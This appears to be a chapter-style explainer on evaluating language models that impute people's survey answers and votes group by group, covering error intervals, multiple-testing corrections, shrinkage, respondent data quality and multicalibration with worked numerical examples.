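Disaggregated evaluation means reporting a model's errors separately for each group instead of as one average. It has five steps: choosing the groups, holding back some of their members' real answers, computing each group's signed error with an uncertainty interval, correcting for the number of groups tested, and using fresh data to check any group that stands out.

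### Choosing groups and reference answers

*Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes confirmatory evaluations, which test hypotheses stated in advance, from exploratory ones, which look for possible problems. A confirmatory evaluation could test the hypothesis that a model understates support for bus routes among residents over 65. An evaluator who checks 40 groups and reports the one with the worst result is exploring, and that result is a reason to investigate further rather than proof of an error. Barocas and colleagues consider most well-known disaggregated evaluations exploratory.

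An evaluation should measure errors for combinations of traits as well as single traits. For example, three commercial systems that guess gender from photographs made more errors on women with darker skin than on women overall or people with darker skin overall. When a model fills in people's votes, the evaluation should also cover the groups with the most at stake, such as people who depend on the bus when the vote affects bus service.

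Evaluators also need to know who belongs to each group, and asking people directly is the safest way to find out. In the United States, analysts who lack data on race often estimate it from surnames and addresses. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) examines how such estimates distort measured differences between groups. Suppose a model's signed error is −20 percentage points for one group and zero for everyone else. If 30% of the people evaluators assign to that group don't belong to it, the measured error will be only about −14 points.

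Existing polls are the cheapest source of reference answers, but they often include few members of small groups, and the model's training data may include the published results. Collecting new answers costs more but lets evaluators recruit enough people from every group. Barocas and colleagues add that recruiting can burden people who are already disadvantaged, some of whom may not want the evaluation.

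Groups should also have answered under similar conditions. A US government test of face recognition found more missed matches for Asian people, but its report noted that their paired photographs might have been taken further apart in time. If a council surveyed older residents in spring and younger ones after a fare rise in autumn, the fare rise could explain a difference in the model's errors between the groups.

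### The interval around one group's error

A group's measured error depends partly on which of its members happened to be in the sample. Qi and colleagues therefore put a 95% interval around every signed error in their simulated elections. For yes-or-no answers, the interval is

$$e_g\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{w_g-e_g^2}{n_g}},$$

where $e_g$ is the signed error, $w_g$ is the share of members whose answer the model gets wrong, and $n_g$ is the number of members in the sample.

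Claude's error for the 89 Native American voters in 2020 was +13.5 points, or 12 too many Democratic votes. If Claude predicted a Democratic vote for 15 people who had voted Republican and a Republican vote for 3 who had voted Democratic, it was wrong about 18 of the 89, or 20%. The interval would then be 13.5 ± 8.9 points, so the real error could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 points, which might not matter much, to about 22.

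This calculation compares each person's imputed vote with their real vote. If the two Democratic shares came from separate samples of 89 people each, the interval would be about ±14 points and would include zero. Evaluators should therefore have the model predict the answers of the same people who gave the reference answers, rather than compare its figure for a group with a poll of other members of that group.

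When only a published poll is available, its uncertainty matters, and it is larger than the sample size suggests. Pew Research Center's *2026 National Public Opinion Reference Survey sample sizes and margins of error* (2026) gives a margin of error of ±8.5 percentage points for its 230 Asian adults. A simple random sample of 230 would have a margin of ±6.5 points. The poll's margin is wider because of its sample design and weighting, which counts some people more than others to match the population. Its estimates for this group are about as precise as those from a simple random sample of 133 people.

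### The worst of 20 groups

Suppose an evaluator examines 20 groups of 100 people each. The model is right about 85% of people in every group, and its mistakes are equally likely to go in either direction, so no group is really misrepresented. Each measured error still has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.15}{100}}\approx 3.9\text{ points}.$$

If the true error is zero for every group, each group's 95% interval still has a 5% chance of excluding zero. With 20 independent groups, the chance that at least one interval does is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%. The largest of the 20 estimated errors will exceed 8 points about half the time.

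Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) show in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* that the usual summaries of group differences, including the gap between the best and worst groups, share this upward bias, which is largest when some groups are small. They propose summarising the differences by their variance, because evaluators can then calculate the expected contribution of noise and subtract it. If the 20 errors have a standard deviation of 6 points, their variance is 36. Subtracting the 15 due to noise leaves 21, so the real errors have a standard deviation of about 4.6 points.

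Repeatedly resampling the data to compute an interval for such a summary adds a second source of noise, which also needs subtracting. When Lum and colleagues made both corrections on a standard income dataset, group differences that had looked statistically significant no longer did.

Lum and colleagues also object to the common practice of dropping small groups to avoid noise, because it excludes the people who may most need the evaluation. A better approach is to keep these groups and require stronger evidence. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of groups. With 20 groups of 100 people each, an error must then exceed about 11.7 points, instead of 7.6, to count as evidence.

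The stricter threshold will miss more real errors. If a group's real error is 8 points, its measured error would exceed the uncorrected threshold a little over half the time, but the corrected one less than one time in five. In an exploratory search, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is a reasonable compromise. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups, rather than the chance of any false alarm at all.

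An evaluator can check flagged groups by collecting fresh data. For example, they might flag three of 20 groups under a lenient threshold and then recruit new members of only those three, which leaves three comparisons to correct for instead of 20. A group picked for having the largest error will usually have a smaller one the second time, because chance helped inflate the first estimate. If the model is wrong about 15% of people, about 640 new members would be enough for an interval of ±3 points.

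Confirming a model's error for a group requires data from new people. Llama's error for Native American voters in 2020 was +13.6 points, almost the same as Claude's, but both models predicted essentially the same voters, so an unusual sample would have affected both.

### Shuffling the labels

Splitting groups more finely makes the worst-group error larger, partly because the new groups are smaller. Qi and colleagues tested whether noise alone could explain the increase when they split racial groups by gender. They kept every voter's real and imputed votes but randomly shuffled the labels "man" and "woman" among voters of the same race. This preserved the size of each subgroup and the error for each race, but removed any connection between gender and error. They repeated the shuffle 1,000 times and counted how often the worst subgroup error was at least as large as the real one.

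| Model and year | Worst error by race (points) | Worst error by race and gender (points) | Worst subgroup (size) | Shuffles at least as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, 2012 | 5.1 | 13.9 | White men (1,205) | 1.0% |
| Claude, 2016 | 7.1 | 17.5 | Hispanic men (80) | 2.5% |
| Claude, 2020 | 13.5 | 14.3 | Native American women (42) | 100% |
| Llama, 2012 | 9.2 | 15.4 | Hispanic men (266) | 7.7% |
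| Llama, 2016 | 12.7 | 21.2 | Hispanic men (80) | 3.0% |
| Llama, 2020 | 13.6 | 17.0 | Native American men (47) | 72% |

Noise is unlikely to explain Claude's results in 2012 and 2016 or Llama's in 2016. None of the three would pass a Bonferroni correction for six tests, which requires a p-value below 0.8%. But by chance alone, an average of only 0.3 of the six results would fall below 5%, so three is a lot, even considering that both models predicted the same voters.

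The 100% for Claude in 2020 comes from arithmetic and is not strong evidence that gender made no difference. Claude gave Native Americans 12 surplus Democratic votes, six among 42 women and six among 47 men. No other division of those votes gives a smaller worst error, so every shuffle had to be at least as bad. Claude's error for men as a whole was −10.6 points that year, but the test could not detect it because the small Native American group determined the result.

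Small subgroups also weaken the test when the worst error is in a large subgroup. The error for the 1,205 White men in 2012 is almost certainly not due to chance, since its interval is only about ±2 points. Some shuffles still produced an error at least as large, presumably because smaller subgroups can have errors of that size by chance. Dividing each subgroup's error by its standard error before picking the worst would reduce this problem.

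A low percentage shows that gender matters within racial groups, but it doesn't show that a particular combination of race and gender has an error beyond those associated with each separately. For the 2016 election, Llama's estimates were 4.7 points too Republican overall, 12.7 points for Hispanic voters and 13.7 points for men. The error was 8 points larger for Hispanic voters than for the whole electorate, and 9 points larger for men. Adding both differences to the overall error gives 21.7 points for Hispanic men, and the measured error was 21.2. The error for Hispanic men seems to combine the model's usual errors for Hispanic voters and for men.

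### Borrowing strength from other groups

If errors often add up like this, results for Hispanic women and for White men contain some information about Hispanic men. Multilevel regression uses such information to improve estimates for small groups. It combines a group's own measured error $e_g$ with the error $m_g$ that related groups would suggest:

$$\tilde e_g=k_g\,e_g+(1-k_g)\,m_g,\qquad k_g=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s_g^2}.$$

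Here $s_g$ is the standard error of the group's own result, and $\tau$ is the typical distance between a group's real error and the error predicted from related groups. The noisier a group's own result, the more the estimate moves towards $m_g$, an effect statisticians call shrinkage.

*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) introduced a shrinkage method for groups that combine several traits. The method estimates from the data how much of the variation in errors comes from each trait, such as sex or age, and how much is specific to a combination. In tests on hospital records and on a language model that guessed people's incomes, its estimates were closer to the full-data results than any competing method's, with the largest gains for small groups. In a speech-recognition test, it did about as well as an older shrinkage method.

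SureMap can also use summary results from other organisations that have tested the same model. In a test with census data from 50 US states and territories, this typically halved the error of the estimates compared with using each group's plain average. None of these tests involved imputed preferences.

Khodak and colleagues warn that shrinkage biases the results towards smaller differences between groups and can make a model look fairer than it is. Suppose groups' real errors typically differ by about 4 points from an expected value of zero. An evaluator has 25 people from one group, and the model wrongly fills in "no" for five of them. The measured error is −20 points with a standard error of 8, so $k_g$ is 0.2 and the estimate shrinks to −4. With 1,600 people and the same measured error, the estimate would be about −19.

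For most groups of 25, −4 is the better guess, because a measured error of −20 is probably mostly chance. But if this is the one group that the model really misrepresents by 20 points, the estimate of −4 understates the error by 16 points. Khodak and colleagues advise looking at intervals as well as estimates, but the interval here, about −11 to +3, would not help much. It excludes the true value because the calculation assumes that errors as large as 20 points hardly ever occur.

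Shrinking estimates can hide large errors for unusual combinations of traits. In the earlier example, the model was off by 25 points for Black Republicans but by only 1 point for Republicans as a whole, and possibly not at all for Black people as a whole. A method that assumes a group's error is the sum of the errors for its traits would shrink the estimate for Black Republicans towards about 1 point. Evaluators should therefore use shrunken estimates to decide where to collect more answers, not to conclude that the model represents a group accurately. They should also publish the unshrunken errors and group sizes alongside the shrunken estimates.

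Borrowing strength also becomes harder when evaluators search very many overlapping groups, which is where multicalibration comes in.

### Missing and bogus respondents

So far we have treated the reference answers as correct. Barocas and colleagues make the same assumption but warn that even a carefully designed evaluation is meaningless if the reference data are wrong in unknown ways. The data may be worse for some groups than for others, which could distort comparisons between them.

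People who don't respond to surveys may have different preferences from those who do. Suppose a third of a group responds and 70% of them support a new clinic, while support is 55% among the rest. Real support is then 60%, but a model that imputes 60% will seem 10 points too low when compared with the respondents. Weighting respondents by age or education helps only if those traits explain the difference. A stronger check is to select some non-respondents at random, make a serious effort to reach them, and compare their answers with those of the original respondents.

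A survey may also leave out part of a group. Pew notes that its figures for Asian adults represent English speakers only. A model could therefore appear accurate for Asian Americans while being wrong about those who don't speak English.

Anyone can join an online opt-in poll for a small reward, and some respondents don't try to answer truthfully. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, analysed a Pew survey of 11,114 opt-in respondents. Ten per cent said they had visited the International Space Station. The survey included four such trap questions, and 18% of respondents answered yes to at least one.

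Bogus respondents disproportionately claim to be under 30 or Hispanic, probably because researchers often seek out those groups. The trap questions flagged Hispanic respondents 22 percentage points more often than White ones. Many of the flagged respondents probably were not Hispanic, so the gap does not mean that Hispanic people are careless. But bogus answers make a model's error for Hispanic people hard to measure. If half of a group supports a policy, but a fifth of the respondents who claim to belong to it are bogus and say yes 80% of the time, the survey will show 56% support, and an accurate model will seem to be 6 points too low.

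Screening can reduce careless answering but does not eliminate it. One sign of careless answering is choosing whichever option comes first. On a question about undocumented immigrants, the share of Hispanic respondents who chose an answer was 17 points higher when it came first. Removing everyone who failed a trap question cut this gap to 9 points, and a commercial screening service cut it to 7. Matching people to a voter register increased the gap to 25 points, because it excluded many honest respondents who had declined to give their names and addresses.

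The choice of screening method also changed the reference answers. Kamala Harris's lead over Donald Trump among Hispanic voters was 9 points before screening, 8 with the trap questions, 16 with the screening service and 19 with the voter register. A model's measured error for this group could therefore differ by about 5 points in vote share depending on how evaluators screened the data. According to Mercer, polls that recruit people offline by random sampling are generally immune to bogus respondents, so they are the better source of reference answers for these groups.

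### People who change their answers

Even sincere people do not always give the same answer twice, and this can make a model appear more accurate for one group than for another when it is equally accurate for both. Suppose everyone has a settled opinion on a yes-or-no question, but members of one group accidentally give the wrong answer 5% of the time and members of another 20% of the time. A model that predicts everyone's settled opinion perfectly would match 95% of the first group's answers and 80% of the second's.

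| | Accidental answers | Same answer when asked twice | Model's measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady group | 5% | 90.5% | 95% |
| Unsteady group | 20% | 68% | 80% |

The model appears 15 points less accurate for the unsteady group. People give the same answer twice if they are right both times or wrong both times, so the third column is $(1-s)^2+s^2$, where $s$ is the chance of accidentally giving the wrong answer.

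Accidental answers also distort the signed error. Suppose 80% of each group really wants something, but accidental answers lower the measured support to 77% in the steady group and 68% in the unsteady one. A perfect model would then appear to overstate support by 3 points in the steady group and 12 points in the unsteady one.

Researchers can check this by asking some members of every group the same questions again and comparing how consistently they answer with how accurately the model predicts their answers. Park and colleagues did this after two weeks in the revised version of their interview study, now titled *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. On average, people repeated 79.5% of their answers to the General Social Survey. The next table shows the gap, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest groups.

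| Groups compared by | People's own consistency | Model's accuracy, demographic description | Model's accuracy, interview and survey answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideology | 5.2 | 7.9 | 5.2 |
| Education | 3.5 | 6.9 | 2.7 |
| Family income | 3.9 | 3.7 | 2.6 |

When the model was given only a demographic description, its accuracy gap by income was no larger than the gap in people's own consistency, so the income gap is weak evidence that the model misrepresents poorer people. The accuracy gap by education was about twice as large, which inconsistency alone would not easily explain. These comparisons are only suggestive because the least consistent group may not be the one the model predicts worst.

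It is tempting to correct for inconsistency by dividing the model's accuracy by people's own consistency, a measure that Park and colleagues planned in advance but moved out of their main results. In the example of the perfect model, this gives 1.05 for the steady group and 1.18 for the unsteady one, so the model now seems better for the group it had seemed worse for. Consistency is not a true ceiling, because two accidental answers can disagree more often than one disagrees with the person's settled opinion. For yes-or-no questions with independent accidents, the actual ceiling is

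$$\frac{1+\sqrt{2c-1}}{2},$$

where $c$ is the share of people who give the same answer twice. This returns the correct 95% and 80%.

Accidental variations in a person's answers may not be independent from one survey to the next, because people can remember what they said. For 131 of their questions, Park and colleagues compared the correlation between answers given two weeks apart with reliability estimates from a survey that questioned people every two years. The correlation averaged 0.81, against an estimated reliability of 0.73, which suggests some effect of memory or of answering online. A group whose members remember their first answers better would look more consistent without having more settled opinions.

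### Different uses of the same scale

Ratings are also hard to compare across groups because groups may mean different things by the same number. Suppose older residents give their local bus a 5 out of 10 and younger residents give it a 7. The older residents may think less of the bus, or they may give lower ratings in general.

Anchoring vignettes can help separate these explanations. A vignette is a short description that everyone rates on the same scale, such as "a bus that comes every 20 minutes and is late once a week". Suppose older residents give this bus a 6 and their own bus a 5, while younger residents give this bus an 8 and their own a 7. Both groups rate their own bus one point lower, so they probably have similar opinions and use the scale differently.

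Suppose older residents rate a bus 5 and other residents rate it 7, although both groups care about it equally, because they use the scale differently. A model that imputes a 7 to everyone would have a signed error of +2 for older residents, even though it may have inferred their opinion of the bus correctly. A model that imputes 5 to older residents and 7 to the others would have no error, but the result is worse for older residents, because a council that adds up the ratings will treat them as caring less about the bus. Comparing imputed ratings with real ones cannot reveal this problem, because both contain the same difference in scale use.

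Vignettes work only if both groups picture the same bus and judge it by the standard they apply to their own bus service. Using several vignettes partly checks this. If one group ranks a frequent but unreliable bus above an infrequent but punctual one and another group does the reverse, their ratings reflect different preferences as well as different uses of the scale. Evaluators can also avoid the scale by asking people to choose between options or divide a fixed budget, although a choice shows less about how strongly they feel.

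### When a group has no reference answers

Evaluators can detect some errors without asking anyone in the group. If a model estimates 62% support with the answer options in one order and 38% in the other, at least one estimate must be off by 12 percentage points or more, whatever the group's true level of support. The same reasoning applies to estimates from two equivalent wordings or two different models. Evaluators can also swap one group's description for another's, as Robbani did, to see whether the model's answers change at all.

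A known vote total sometimes limits how high or low support within a group could be. Suppose a town voted 80% in favour of a clinic, and people over 50 cast 40% of the votes. Even if everyone under 50 voted yes, they supplied only 60 of the 80 percentage points, so at least half of the older voters must have voted yes. A model that estimates the older voters' support at 35% is therefore at least 15 points too low. This check is of little use for small minorities, because if a group cast only 10% of the votes, its support could be anywhere from 0% to 100% with the same total.

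These checks can expose some errors but can't show that a model is right. Several models may agree because they learned from the same text, and a model may give the same wrong answer under every wording. A model's accuracy on other questions or similar groups is only weak evidence, since errors often change size and direction from one question to the next. Without reference answers, evaluators cannot measure the signed error for a group or tell whether the model exaggerates how much that group differs from others.

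Even a few real answers from a group are much more useful than none for checking a model. With 30 randomly chosen members of the group, the interval around the signed error is roughly ±15 points. That is too wide to show that the model is accurate, but a sample of this size would usually reveal an error of 20 points.

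## Calibration within groups and multicalibration

A model can impute a probability instead of a definite answer, such as a 70% chance that a resident supports a new clinic. Its predictions are calibrated if, among all the people given a prediction of 70%, about 70% really do support the clinic, and the same holds for every other prediction. If $f(X)$ is the prediction for a person with description $X$, and $Y$ is 1 for support and 0 for opposition, calibration means that

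$$P(Y=1\mid f(X)=p)=p$$

for every prediction $p$ that the model makes. (Survey statisticians also use the word for weighting respondents to match known population totals, which is a different procedure.)

Suppose a town has two groups of equal size, and 80% of one and 40% of the other support the clinic. A model that predicts 60% for everyone is perfectly calibrated, because 60% of the town supports the clinic. But its signed error is −20 percentage points for the more supportive group and +20 for the other, so it fails subgroup calibration, which requires predictions to be calibrated within each group.

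### Calibrated stereotypes

A model that predicts 80% for everyone in the first group and 40% for everyone in the second is calibrated within both, and both signed errors are zero. But its predictions don't distinguish between members of the same group, so they can't show which fifth of the first group opposes the clinic. In *Low-Degree Multicalibration*, Gopalan, Kim and colleagues (2022) use the term "algorithmic stereotyping" for similar predictions about every member of a diverse group.

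The harm depends on how an organiser uses the predictions. Adding up the probabilities gives the right level of support in each group, but replacing each probability with the more likely answer gives 100% support in the first group and 0% in the second.

A model that is calibrated within a group can understate how much the group's members differ but cannot exaggerate it. A calibrated prediction equals the average real probability among the people who receive it, and these averages cannot vary more than the probabilities being averaged.

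Squared error, the average of $(Y-f(X))^2$, helps separate informative predictions from uninformative ones. It is 0.24 for the model that predicts 60% for everyone, 0.20 for the one that predicts 80% and 40%, and 0 for a model that predicts every resident's answer correctly and with certainty. All three models are calibrated over the whole town.

### Calibration by race in older models

In *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) tested whether 17 language models could estimate an American's chance of earning more than $50,000 a year. Each prompt listed ten facts from census data, such as age, race and place of birth. They took the probabilities of the two answer letters, averaged them over both orders of the answers, and compared them with the real incomes of 160,000 people.

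Calibration was poor. Base models gave probabilities close to 50%, while models trained to follow instructions often gave probabilities near 0% or 100%. Asking the instruction-trained models to state a probability usually improved their calibration. GPT-4o mini's predictions differed from the real frequencies by an average of 24 percentage points when it chose a letter, but by 5 when it stated a probability.

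Cruz and colleagues also checked calibration within the three largest racial groups. The two worst models, the instruction-trained versions of Mixtral 8x22B and Yi 34B, scored Black people on average 17 and 13 points lower, respectively, than Asian people with the same real chance of a high income. Lower average incomes could explain a lower average score, but not these gaps. The other models had no gaps this large, and some base models did the reverse, giving Black people scores that were too high compared with the other groups.

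These models date from 2024 or earlier, and income is a fact rather than a preference, so the gaps don't show how current models impute votes. But the gaps illustrate why subgroup calibration matters for any decision with a cut-off. If the same score corresponds to different actual rates in two groups, a single cut-off treats the groups differently. *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (2024) describes a system for selecting patients for extra care whose calibration errors differed by race.

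### Many overlapping groups at once

Checking three racial groups is easy, but everyone belongs to many groups. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026) combined up to three of seven traits in Pew survey data, which gave 1,791 groups per question with at least 20 respondents each. According to its full title, models simulate such identities "with a budget of one to two dimensions", so a person described by three traits may get an answer that reflects only one or two of them.

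Hebert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Multicalibration*, introduced a stricter standard. Multicalibration is calibration that holds at once within every group in a large, possibly overlapping collection. Write $g(X)=1$ if a person belongs to group $g$. A model is multicalibrated for a collection $\mathcal{G}$ if

$$E[\,Y-f(X)\mid f(X)=p,\ g(X)=1\,]=0$$

for every group $g$ in $\mathcal{G}$ and every prediction $p$ that the model makes in that group.

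No real model meets this exactly, so practical definitions allow some error. Let $S$ be the set of people in one group who receive one prediction, $P(S)$ their share of the population, and $\Delta$ the average of their true values minus the prediction. A simple version requires that $P(S)\,\Delta^2\le\varepsilon$ for every such set, where $\varepsilon$ is a small number.

This tolerance is looser for small groups. With $\varepsilon=0.001$, the prediction for a set containing 10% of the population can be off by up to 10 points, but for a set containing 1% it can be off by up to 32. In the earlier example, a model's prediction was 25 points too low for Black Republicans, who made up 4% of their party. If a third of the population is Republican, Black Republicans are about 1.3% of the population, and the tolerance for them is about 27 points, so the 25-point error would be allowed. Evaluators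 who want to protect a small group must choose $\varepsilon$ with that group in mind or give the group its own tolerance.

### Correcting the predictions step by step

The standard algorithm starts with any model's predictions and reference answers from some people. It finds the group and prediction level with the largest $P(S)\,\Delta^2$, shifts those people's predictions by $\Delta$, and repeats until no set's $P(S)\,\Delta^2$ exceeds the tolerance. This adjusts the predictions without changing the language model.

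Suppose a town has 100 residents in each of four categories, and the model predicts 60% support for everyone. The collection contains two overlapping groups, older residents and renters, and the tolerance is 0.001.

| Residents | Real support | Initial prediction | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older renters | 80% | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| Older owners | 80% | 60% | 80% | 80% |
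| Younger renters | 40% | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| Younger owners | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

In round 1, older residents are half the town and their support is 20 points above the prediction, so $P(S)\,\Delta^2=0.5\times0.2^2=0.02$. The predictions for renters appear accurate, because renters' average support is exactly the predicted 60%. The algorithm raises the prediction for all older residents to 80%.

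This correction creates a new error, because renters now have an average prediction of 70% but real support of 60%. In round 2, the algorithm checks renters at each prediction level. The 80% prediction is correct, but renters with a 60% prediction really have 40% support, which gives $0.25\times0.2^2=0.01$. The algorithm lowers their prediction to 40% and stops, because every set now has the right average.

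The algorithm found younger renters, a group nobody had listed, because they were the renters whose prediction was still 60%. Similarly, checking Black people at each prediction level could pick out Black Republicans if the model gives them a different prediction than it gives other Black people and the tolerance is small enough.

The algorithm always stops, because every shift lowers the squared error. Within a set $S$, the average of $(Y-p)^2$ is the variance of people's answers plus $\Delta^2$. Moving the prediction from $p$ to $p+\Delta$ removes the $\Delta^2$, so the squared error over the whole population falls by $P(S)\,\Delta^2$. The algorithm makes a shift only if this drop is more than $\varepsilon$. Since the squared error starts at 1 or less and cannot go below 0, there can be at most $1/\varepsilon$ shifts, or 1,000 for a tolerance of 0.001. In the example, the squared error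 falls from 0.23 to 0.21 and then to 0.20.

Practical versions of the algorithm also round the predictions to a fixed grid to avoid splitting people into ever smaller sets. Rounding can add a little error back. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) gives a limit of $4/\alpha^2$ iterations for the version with rounding, where $\alpha$ is the tolerance in the paper's definition.

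### Multiaccuracy, and the correction of a single average

A weaker goal, called multiaccuracy, requires only that the average prediction match the average real answer in each group:

$$E[\,g(X)\,(Y-f(X))\,]=0\quad\text{for every } g \text{ in } \mathcal{G}.$$

In other words, every group's signed error is zero. A single linear regression can achieve this by adding a fixed correction for each group a person belongs to and choosing the corrections that minimise squared error. In the town above, with a third correction for all residents, the regression subtracts 5 points from everyone, adds 30 for older residents and subtracts 10 for renters. The predictions, in the order of the table, become 75%, 85%, 45% and 55%. The averages for older residents (80%) and renters (60%) are now correct, but every category is still off by 5 points.

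Multiaccuracy also permits extreme overconfidence. If half of a group supports the clinic, a model could predict 100% for a random half of the members and 0% for the rest, and the group's signed error would be zero. A calibration check would expose this, because only about half of the people predicted at 100% would support the clinic. Such predictions are adequate for an organiser who needs only the group's total, but not for one who uses them to decide which members to consult.

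The simplest correction of this kind covers a single group, the whole population. In its basic form, it takes the population's average imputed answer and adds the average of $y_i-\hat y_i$, the real answer minus the imputed one, among a sample of people who gave real answers. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, used language models to answer two surveys on nutrition, politics and economics, then corrected the averages with a sample of real answers. The correction reduced the bias from between 24% and 86% to below 5%. They also found that, with a fixed number of human answers, it was better to use most of them for the correction than for fine-tuning the model.

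Correcting a model's overall average can make its estimate for a particular group worse. In the earlier vote on a swimming pool, the model's error was +10 points in the town and −20 in the village, or −5 overall. Adding 5 points to both estimates corrects the overall average, but the errors become +15 and −15, so the town's estimate gets worse. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* points out that correcting one average does not generally guarantee that others will be accurate. Correcting both estimates requires a separate adjustment for each place, and therefore enough real answers from each.

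The model's predictions may then contribute little. The review reports that Krsteski and colleagues' best result was on a question about diet, where the corrected predictions improved precision as much as adding about 14% more respondents would have. That gain depended on tuning the weight given to the predictions. At full weight, the estimates were less precise than those from people's answers alone.

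### How many people the method needs

Multicalibration requires more answers than multiaccuracy because it divides each group by prediction level. Estimating support to within 10 points at one level takes about 100 group members. If a group makes up 5% of the population and its members are spread evenly over ten levels, a random sample must have about 20,000 people to include 100 group members at each level. Recruiting directly from the group would take 1,000 people.

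By comparison, the number of groups matters little. With 1,791 groups and ten prediction levels, there are 17,910 sets to check. A Bonferroni correction for that many tests makes each interval about 2.4 times as wide, and offsetting that takes about six times as many people per set. Small groups are the bigger problem, because most combinations of traits are rare. In a group with 20 respondents, the margin of error on real support is about ±22 percentage points, even before the group is divided by prediction level.

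When sets are this small, the algorithm can respond to chance variation and change predictions that were right. Detommaso and colleagues reduce this risk by grouping everyone whose prediction is at or below a given level, instead of exactly at it, so each set contains more people. Another safeguard is to hold out some respondents and stop when further shifts no longer improve the predictions for them.

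### Why finding the worst group is hard

Evaluators can list a few thousand groups, but not every group that 20 yes-or-no traits could define. A group's definition can require, exclude or ignore each trait, which gives about 3.5 billion possible groups.

Checking calibration for one trait at a time can miss errors for combinations of traits. Suppose a model predicts 60% support for everyone, while real support is 40% among older renters and younger owners and 80% among older owners and younger renters. If these four groups are equally large, the model is perfectly calibrated for older residents, younger residents, renters and owners, yet it is 20 points off for each of the four groups. Kearns, Neel, Roth and Wu (2018) call this kind of pattern "fairness gerrymandering", after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favor one party. The two-round example avoided it only because the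 first correction had separated older renters from younger ones.

An algorithm can search for a rule that predicts the model's errors, such as "people who rent and are under 65 have lower support than predicted", instead of working from a list of groups. This makes the search an ordinary machine learning problem. Kearns and colleagues proved that this search is no easier than a standard problem in learning theory, which is to find a rule that does slightly better than chance whenever a good one exists. For many rich collections of rules, theorists expect that no algorithm can solve this problem quickly in every case. Gopalan and colleagues explain that being able to solve it is necessary and sufficient for multicalibration.

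That result concerns the worst case, and ordinary learning software often finds useful rules in real data. But failing to find a badly predicted group does not prove there is none, because the software may have missed one.

Evaluators may also be unsure who belongs to which group. *Learning With Multi-Group Guarantees For Clusterable Subpopulations* (Dai, Haghtalab and Zhao, 2024) proposes dividing each person's error among groups according to the probability of membership, rather than assigning it all to the likeliest group. If a resident has a 70% chance of belonging to one group and a 30% chance of belonging to another, 70% of the error counts towards the first and 30% towards the second. However, the mathematics assumes that among people with the same known traits, group membership is unrelated to the outcome. That is doubtful for preferences, since a group's members may share experiences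 that the recorded traits leave out.

### From yes or no to ratings and utilities

When a question has several answer options, a model has to assign a probability to each. If it states probabilities in steps of 10%, it can make 11 different predictions on a yes-or-no question, 1,001 on a question with five options, and 92,378 on one with ten. Multicalibration would need enough people in each group for each of these predictions. Gopalan and colleagues show that the amount of data required grows exponentially with the number of options, which makes full multicalibration impractical for questions with more than a few options.

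They propose a compromise, low-degree multicalibration, whose data needs grow much more slowly. For yes-or-no answers, its second level adds to multiaccuracy the condition that

$$E[\,g(X)\,f(X)\,(Y-f(X))\,]=0.$$

This condition gives more weight to errors on high predictions. The overconfident model that predicted 100% for a random half of a group and 0% for the rest would fail it, because its errors on the high predictions would no longer cancel out its errors on the low ones.

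Ordered answers such as ratings allow another shortcut. We can split a rating from 0 to 4 into four yes-or-no questions, which ask whether it is above 0, 1, 2 and 3. If the probabilities of yes are 90%, 80%, 50% and 20%, the expected rating is their sum, 2.4. So when a group's average predicted probability is right for each question, its average predicted rating is right too.

Utilities can also replace $Y$ directly. Once they are on a scale from 0 to 1, calibration means that the average elicited utility is 0.7 among members of a group who have an imputed utility of 0.7. The algorithm and the proof that it stops still work, because they rely only on averages and on the squared error staying between 0 and 1.

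Calibrated utilities can still obscure a minority within a group, fail to capture which preferences occur together, and reproduce differences in how groups use a rating scale. A related criterion, decision calibration, requires accuracy only about the consequences of the decisions being considered.

### Where multicalibration is already in use

Detommaso and colleagues applied multicalibration to confidence scores, which estimate the chance that a language model's answer is correct. They point out that these scores could be too high for academic citations and too low for the capitals of US states, yet calibrated on average. They therefore grouped similar questions, and had the language model sort questions by answering yes-or-no questions about each one.

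Errors can go unnoticed even within these groups. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) examined answers about computer security with confidence scores between 70% and 80% after calibration by topic.

| Written reasoning before the answer | Average confidence | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Considered several plausible answers | 75.6% | 50.0% |
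| Did not | 76.4% | 90.6% |
| All answers in this range | 76.1% | 74.7% |

The errors in the first two rows almost cancelled out. On four sets of questions, adding groups based on the model's reasoning reduced the squared error by 4.5% to 15.0% compared with calibration by topic alone. Errors in imputed votes could cancel out in the same way if they were opposite for two parts of a demographic group, such as older people who drive and older people who depend on the bus.

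The largest reported use of multicalibration is at Meta. *MCGRAD* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by people who work there, describes software that needs only a list of traits, not a list of groups. The software trains decision trees, which sort people by a series of simple questions, to correct a model's predictions using those traits and the predictions themselves. It then repeats the process on the corrected predictions. Including the predictions as an input lets the trees isolate the same sets of people as the standard algorithm does, namely members of a group whose predictions are at a particular level. If the first round makes results worse on data held aside, the software keeps the original predictions.

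Hundreds of Meta's models use the method. In live comparisons, it did significantly better than a standard calibration method for 24 of 27 models. In another comparison across more than 120 models, it improved overall calibration for 86% of them and a standard measure of prediction error for 89%. These results show that the method works at scale, but companies like Meta can record far more outcomes than a council can collect by surveying residents.

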